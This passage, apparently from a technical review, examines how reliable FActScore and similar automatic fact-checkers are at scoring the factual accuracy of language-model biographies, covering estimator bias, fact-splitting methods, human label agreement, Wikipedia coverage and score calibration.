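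The human-labelled biographies give some evidence that LLaMA+NP's scores are closer to the truth. On those biographies, the ChatGPT estimator overestimated both InstructGPT and ChatGPT, while LLaMA+NP came within 1.4 points of the human scores. But these biases may not carry over to other people, even for the same subject model. The ChatGPT estimator scored the two models 6.5 and 6.4 points higher than LLaMA+NP did on the 183 labelled people, and 11.1 and 11.2 points higher on the 500 new people. At least one estimator's bias must therefore have changed by several points, although Min and colleagues selected both groups in the same way. Without human labels for the new texts, we can't tell which estimator's bias changed.

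### Rebuilding the estimator with open models

To choose the models for OpenFActScore, Lage and Ostermann first tested how well four open models split sentences into atomic facts. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare each model's facts with those human annotators had revised. Gemma scored 0.867 and Olmo 0.864, ahead of Llama 3.1 at 0.813 and Qwen at 0.619. They chose Olmo for splitting because its developers have published its training data as well as its weights.

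They chose Gemma to check facts, which had the lowest total error on the human-labelled biographies, while Olmo had the highest. The paper's text and table disagree about the direction of the errors. The text describes negative errors as underestimates, but the table's errors are the human score minus the estimate, so a negative number means the estimate was too high. By the table's scores, Olmo's estimates were too high for all three models, while Gemma's were too high for InstructGPT and ChatGPT and too low for PerplexityAI.

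Scores from the combination of Olmo and Gemma correlate above 0.99 with those from both original estimators across the ten models. Lage and Ostermann write that the ranking stays the same. It does match the ChatGPT estimator's ranking, but LLaMA+NP puts the top two models in the opposite order. The combination's scores are also far lower. GPT-4 gets 50.1%, 23 points below its score from the ChatGPT estimator. Comparing that 50.1% with InstructGPT's 52.8% from the ChatGPT estimator would wrongly suggest that InstructGPT was more accurate.

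Olmo's way of splitting the text is a plausible cause of the drop, but Lage and Ostermann did not test it separately. Gemma's verdicts alone don't seem to explain the drop. When Gemma checked the human-revised facts in InstructGPT's biographies, the score was 48.8%, slightly above the ChatGPT estimator's 47.6%. In the full OpenFActScore pipeline, InstructGPT gets only 35.9% on the 500 new people, against 52.8% from the ChatGPT estimator. Refusals can't be the reason either, because InstructGPT almost never refused.

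### Changing how the text is split

Wanner and colleagues tested splitting separately. They kept the same twelve models' biographies and the same LLaMA+NP verification method, and changed only how the pipeline produced atomic facts. Six methods prompted a language model with different instructions, examples or grammatical information. A seventh used a grammatical parser to extract phrases, which a language model then turned into sentences.

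The six prompting methods gave average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%. Two methods at opposite extremes, one producing about 20 facts per biography and the other about 44, both averaged 33.0%. The method that produced more facts follows an idea from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, that each basic statement should give a property of one thing or a relation between two things. The choice of method mattered somewhat more for individual models. GPT-4's score, for example, ranged from 51.1% to 56.1%.

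The parser lowered the average to 24.1% and changed the order at the top, with ChatGPT first, Alpaca 65B second and GPT-4 third. It also produced many bad facts, such as "the bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees. Only 86% of its facts followed from the original sentences, compared with 94% to 98% for the prompting methods. When the parser invents a false statement, FActScore counts it against the model being evaluated.

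To avoid this, Wanner and colleagues recommend first checking each atomic fact against its source sentence and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support. To compare splitters, they propose DecompScore, the average number of facts per biography that pass this check. The Russell-inspired method scored 42.3 and FActScore's original prompt scored 31.7. A higher DecompScore indicates more detailed splitting, but it doesn't show that the FActScore is closer to a human one.

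In one run, Wanner and colleagues used the original prompt but replaced text-davinci-003 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a newer and cheaper model. The scores correlated at 0.98 with the published ones, but ChatGPT's fell from 60.4% to 52.2%. The drop is probably due mainly to refusals, which they left in the data, rather than to the new splitter. All six models that had refused at least 9% of prompts lost between 1.7 and 8.2 points, while the other six, which had refused almost none, changed by at most 1.9 points.

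Vicuna 13B also scored below Vicuna 7B in this run, reversing the finding that the larger model was more accurate. Discarding extracted facts that the source sentences did not support restored the original order and brought ChatGPT back to 59.9%. Refusals probably explain this too, because an apology contains no biographical facts and the splitter may produce some anyway.

Newer models seem to split text into claims very reliably. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, manually checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses. They found that 409 (99.8%) were faithful to the response and that only three claims had been left out. Thirteen claims were correct but hard to understand without the surrounding text, which can cause problems when a model evaluates each claim alone. Only three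 of the 15 responses were biographies; the rest covered chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

Bouchard and colleagues also scored newer models on FActScore's 500 biography prompts. GPT-4o got 79.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.3% and GPT-4o mini 64.7%. These scores can't be placed in the 2023 ranking, because they come from a different splitter and evaluator model and leave out subjective claims. So they don't show that GPT-4o mini is less accurate than the original ChatGPT, which got 71.6% from the ChatGPT estimator.

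### A comparison with human scores

Testing the ranking itself requires human labels for more models. Chiang and Lee collected some for *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, but they studied a particular kind of error. They gave language models Wikipedia passages about people who share a name and asked for a biography, and the models sometimes merged two people into one. For example, Llama-2-13b-chat gave Dick Hanley the birth year of a swimmer and the death year of an American football coach. Each fact is true of some Dick Hanley, so ordinary FActScore gives the text a perfect score.

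D-FActScore, a variant of FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks every fact in the group against that page alone. Three fact-checkers labelled 100 biographies from each of three models, and an automatic pipeline based on GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT scored the same biographies.

| Subject model | D-FActScore, human | D-FActScore, automatic | FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic |
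|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 92.1 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 83.2 | 88.5 | 91.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 78.4 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The automatic D-FActScores rank the three models in the same order as the human scores do, but with smaller gaps between them. The matching order is encouraging but limited evidence, since a random ranking would match one time in six.

For individual biographies, the correlation between automatic and human D-FActScores was 0.75 across all three models. It was 0.76 for Tulu and 0.74 for Llama, but only 0.51 for ChatGPT. Chiang and Lee attribute the low figure to ChatGPT's scores lying mostly between 90% and 100%, where small errors have a large effect on the correlation. Scores in the twelve-model study covered a wide range, which made the correlation less sensitive to errors.

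The automatic version of ordinary FActScore ranked Llama and Tulu in the wrong order. Human annotators placed Llama 2.9 points above Tulu, but the estimator placed Tulu 0.5 points above Llama because it overestimated Tulu by 3.9 points and Llama by only 0.5.

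## Later checks of single verdicts, human labels and evidence

When the estimator and a human annotator disagree about a fact, the estimator may have misjudged the evidence, the annotator may have made a mistake, or Wikipedia may lack the information needed to check it. The original study counts every such disagreement as an estimator error in its error figures. Later studies examine the verdicts, the labels and the evidence separately, but only some use FActScore's own labels or estimator. The others test similar checkers, so their percentages don't apply directly to FActScore.

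### Whether the human labels are right

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of FActScore's human labels. Its checker, SAFE, splits a text into facts much as FActScore does, but looks for evidence with Google searches. The researchers ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled, and it gave the same label for 72%. They then looked up 100 of the disputed facts, with full access to the web, and found SAFE right in 76 cases.

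If those 100 facts are typical, about 21% of all the labels are wrong (76% of the 28% in dispute). This probably overstates the annotators' mistakes. They were right to label a fact Not-supported if Wikipedia left it out, even when a web search could confirm it. SAFE's developers settled the disputes themselves.

Min and colleagues found fewer mistakes when they checked only against Wikipedia. They reviewed 30 PerplexityAI facts labeled Not-supported. Thirteen contradicted a specific Wikipedia sentence, seven were claims that a page would have mentioned if they were true, and five were subjective. Three were mislabeled, typically because the person's own page left the information out. One of these was Zamfir Arbore's job at *Românul*, which the annotator missed, as the retriever would have. Correcting a tenth of the Not-supported labels would raise PerplexityAI's score by only about one point.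 Because they reviewed only Not-supported facts, Min and colleagues could not find facts wrongly labeled Supported.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues asked two graduate students to label 200 claims from the FActScore dataset, and the students agreed on 73%. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77%. The paper treats the dataset as a list of people with Wikipedia pages and has its models write new biographies of them, so the 200 claims are probably new too, and the result shows how hard this kind of labelling is rather than how many of the 2023 labels are wrong.

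Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, also found low agreement when two of them labelled 300 claims. The table compares these studies with the original. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The original study's kappas are approximate, calculated from its label shares.

| Labelled facts | Annotators | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
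|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, InstructGPT | Paid fact-checkers | 96 | 0.93 |
| Min and colleagues, ChatGPT | Paid fact-checkers | 90 | 0.82 |
| Min and colleagues, PerplexityAI | Paid fact-checkers | 88 | 0.73 |
| *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, 786 facts | Three students | 87 (all three agree) | 0.77 |
| Amatya and colleagues, web evidence | Two of the researchers | 78 | 0.50 |
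| Chen and colleagues, 200 claims | Two graduate students | 73 | not reported |

Differences in study design explain some of this spread. The original annotators had passed a qualification test and judged facts that other people had already edited. Amatya and colleagues used unedited machine-generated claims, and both annotators judged that 24 of these were not claims at all. Amatya and colleagues also sampled equal numbers of claims that the automatic checker had accepted and rejected, so chance agreement was lower than in a set where most facts are true.

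People would still disagree about some facts even if they checked them with perfect care. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports a review of 50 facts on which its three students had disagreed, only 24% of which involved a plain error. Most of the other disagreements depended on interpretation or strictness. For example, the students disagreed about whether *City of Men* is a TV series, because a film has the same title.

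The agreement rates give a rough estimate of how often human labels are wrong. If two annotators label facts as true or false and each makes independent mistakes at rate e, they agree on a share 1 − 2e(1 − e) of the facts. Agreement of 73% then means that each annotator is wrong about 16% of the time, and agreement of 90% means about 5%. Some of the roughly 15% of the ChatGPT estimator's verdicts that were counted as wrong on ChatGPT's biographies may therefore reflect wrong labels. The calculation misses mistakes that annotators share, such as when both check only the biography subject's own page.

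GPT-5 nano agreed with each student about as well as the students agreed with each other. Its agreement was slightly higher, but that doesn't show it was more accurate than they were. With 200 claims, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so the difference could be chance.

### Whether Wikipedia contains enough evidence

Min and colleagues tested Wikipedia's coverage by searching the wider web for 30 unsupported facts about little-known people, and found that three were true. With so few cases, the share of such facts that are true could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. If it were 10% for all of ChatGPT's unsupported facts, counting the true ones as correct would add about three points to its score.

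A later comparison, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, suggests a bigger problem. It tests FActScore's estimator, SAFE and a new checker called BAFE on 786 facts from 18 biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Three students, who could search the entire web, judged whether each fact was true, and the majority vote decided the label.

| Checker | Agreement with the students (%) | Cost per text | Minutes per text |
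|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0 | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5 | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3 | $0.07 | 7.2 |

BAFE first checks each fact against a Wikipedia page and keeps any verdict of "supported". If the fact is rejected, GPT-4o mini rewrites it to make sense on its own, runs one Google search and judges it from the top five results. A fact therefore needs to pass only one of BAFE's two checks, whereas the LLaMA+NP estimator has two different checks and requires a fact to pass both.

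This comparison tests FActScore's estimator against a standard it was not built to meet. For example, in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, the estimator rejects the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because only Wikipedia's page on the film confirms it. The 70% figure therefore measures how well the estimator identifies true facts in general, and its accuracy about Wikipedia support alone could be higher.

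SAFE agreed with the students less often than BAFE did, despite running five searches per fact. It rejected a statement that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because the short extracts from Google did not mention this directly, although his Wikipedia page describes his stage career at length. BAFE's lead over SAFE amounts to 38 facts in 18 texts, and BAFE's developers organised the labelling, so this lead is less secure than the large gap between FActScore and both web-based checkers.

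Amatya and colleagues isolated the effect of the evidence more directly, using a successor to FActScore called VeriScore. It extracts only verifiable claims and normally compares each with ten web search results. They took biographies from Llama 3.1 8B and from five versions of it trained to be more factual. They then rechecked the same claims with the same evaluator model, using only the person's Wikipedia article as evidence.

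Precision fell by about 20 points for every version that wrote full-length answers. For the original Llama, it fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while nearly all the claims Wikipedia supported also had support on the web.

The ranking also changed. Models trained with two of the methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored below the original Llama with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia. Only FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A FActScore based on Wikipedia can therefore favour a model whose facts are the kind Wikipedia records.

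The drop could come from missing information in Wikipedia or from the search used in the Wikipedia check, which matched words in pieces of only 25 words and could miss evidence spread across a page. When the two annotators agreed on what the article supported, they confirmed 76% of the automatic acceptances and 78% of the rejections.

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured this kind of loss with a different checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. On WiCE, a set of human-written claims for Wikipedia verification, the checker accepted 84% of supported claims when given a long document whole, but only 63% when given each 500-word piece separately. FActScore's estimator probably loses less, because it processes its passages together.

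### How often single verdicts are right

Amatya and colleagues used their 300 claims to check VeriScore's verdicts. On the 203 claims where both annotators judged the web evidence the same way, VeriScore's verdicts matched theirs 84% of the time. VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

VeriScore's precision figures are therefore probably too low. The original Llama's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0. Applying the audit's percentages would give about 17 supported claims, or 62% instead of 43%. This is only an illustration, because the audit leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed and balances the types of claim.

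FActScore's ChatGPT estimator tends to make the opposite mistake. In the reconstructed figures for ChatGPT's biographies, it is correct on about 83% of the facts it accepts and 88% of those it rejects. For LLaMA+NP, the figures are about 79% and 71%. A rejection from one checker can therefore be much more reliable than a rejection from another.

A Japanese benchmark shows how much verdicts depend on finding the right passage. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading social media posts. Six models classified 1,738 of these claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The table gives the range of the models' macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) when they saw only the claim and the stated evidence.

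| Evidence in the prompt | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| The deciding passage | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The six models performed similarly when they were given the deciding passage, but differed much more when they had to find it among several pages. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that most of the ChatGPT estimator's mistakes involved missing evidence. Newer evaluator models may help by picking out the relevant text, but they cannot use a passage that the retriever does not supply.

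Giving the evaluator more context can also backfire. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and full answer, the four open models labelled far more claims as supported. One of them, LLM-jp-4, went from 54% to 93%, although its instructions were to judge only the claim itself.

All six models were also 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details, although the difference was statistically significant for only three models. A score that weights every fact equally, as FActScore does, can hide this weakness because supporting details outnumber direct answers.

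### How equal accuracy can produce opposite totals

Godbole and Jia tested whether accurate verdicts lead to accurate totals. They compared five checkers, none of them FActScore's estimator, with human labels on 11 datasets of summaries and answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

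On a dataset of dialogue summaries called TofuEval-MediaSum, GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had nearly the same balanced accuracy but made different mistakes:

| | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| Unsupported claims accepted (%) | 59.3 | 37.3 |
| Supported claims rejected (%) | 3.7 | 25.1 |
| Headroom according to the checker (%) | 6.3 | 29.7 |
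| Headroom according to humans (%) | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Difference (points) | −12.3 | +11.2 |

Headroom, the room left for improvement, is the share of unsupported claims in the best system's output. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 Turbo would conclude that the task was nearly solved, while one who relied on MiniCheck-RoBERTa would conclude that a large problem remained.

The checkers also made mistakes when comparing systems. Godbole and Jia count a pair of systems as wrongly ordered if the human labels show a statistically significant difference and the checker does not, or the other way round. GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of pairs wrong on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 20%. In most of these errors, the checker missed a significant difference or showed one that the human labels did not, rather than reversing the order. Godbole and Jia state in a footnote that no checker significantly reversed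 a pair, but their detailed results include one such case, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's estimates correlated highly with the human figures but still ranked some systems in the wrong order. Across six datasets with six systems each, the average Pearson correlation was 0.90, while the average Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of each pair of systems, was 0.67. That tau corresponds to about two or three of the 15 pairs in each dataset being in the wrong order.

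### Correcting the total with a labelled sample

A sample of human labels can help correct a biased total. Written out, the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend is:

true share = (accepted share − false-acceptance rate) ÷ (true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate)

The true- and false-acceptance rates are the shares of supported and unsupported facts that the estimator accepts. Suppose it accepts 65% of the facts in a new set of biographies, and the labelled sample gives rates of 95% and 25%. The corrected share is

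(0.65 − 0.25) ÷ (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.57

The result depends heavily on the two rates. For example, it would be 50% with a true false-acceptance rate of 35%, and 62.5% with a rate of 15%. Twenty unsupported facts are too few to rule out either rate, because an estimate of 25% from such a sample has a standard error of about ten points. The labelled sample therefore needs plenty of unsupported facts, however many facts it contains in total.

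An alternative is to tune the threshold (the score above which the checker accepts a claim) until the checker's total for the labelled sample matches the human total. Godbole and Jia compared both methods using Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and six language models. They labelled one model's output, applied the result to the other five, and repeated this for each model. The table gives the average error in the share of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

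| Texts | No correction | Formula | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Business descriptions (Yelp) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula increased the average error on three of the four datasets. The increase was largest when the labelled output came from a very accurate model. On the CNN/DM summaries, only 0.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims were unsupported, which left very few examples for estimating the false-acceptance rate. Calibrating on that model's output raised the average error from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Calibrating on any of the four models with at least 4.8% unsupported claims reduced the error to between 1.8 and 2.4 points.

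The formula also fails when the rates differ between the labelled model and the new one. For example, LLaMA+NP's rates for ChatGPT gave a poor correction for InstructGPT. The formula becomes unstable when the estimator accepts supported and unsupported facts at similar rates, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Tuning the threshold worked better, but only when Godbole and Jia chose it to match the correct total. Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy instead increased the average error on all four datasets. Matching the total relies on mistakes cancelling out, so it can make a model's score more accurate without improving the individual verdicts.

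A FActScore user could tune the cut-offs for LLaMA's verdicts and the nonparametric test. The ChatGPT estimator has no cut-off to tune, so its users are left with the formula, which needs a good sample of unsupported facts.
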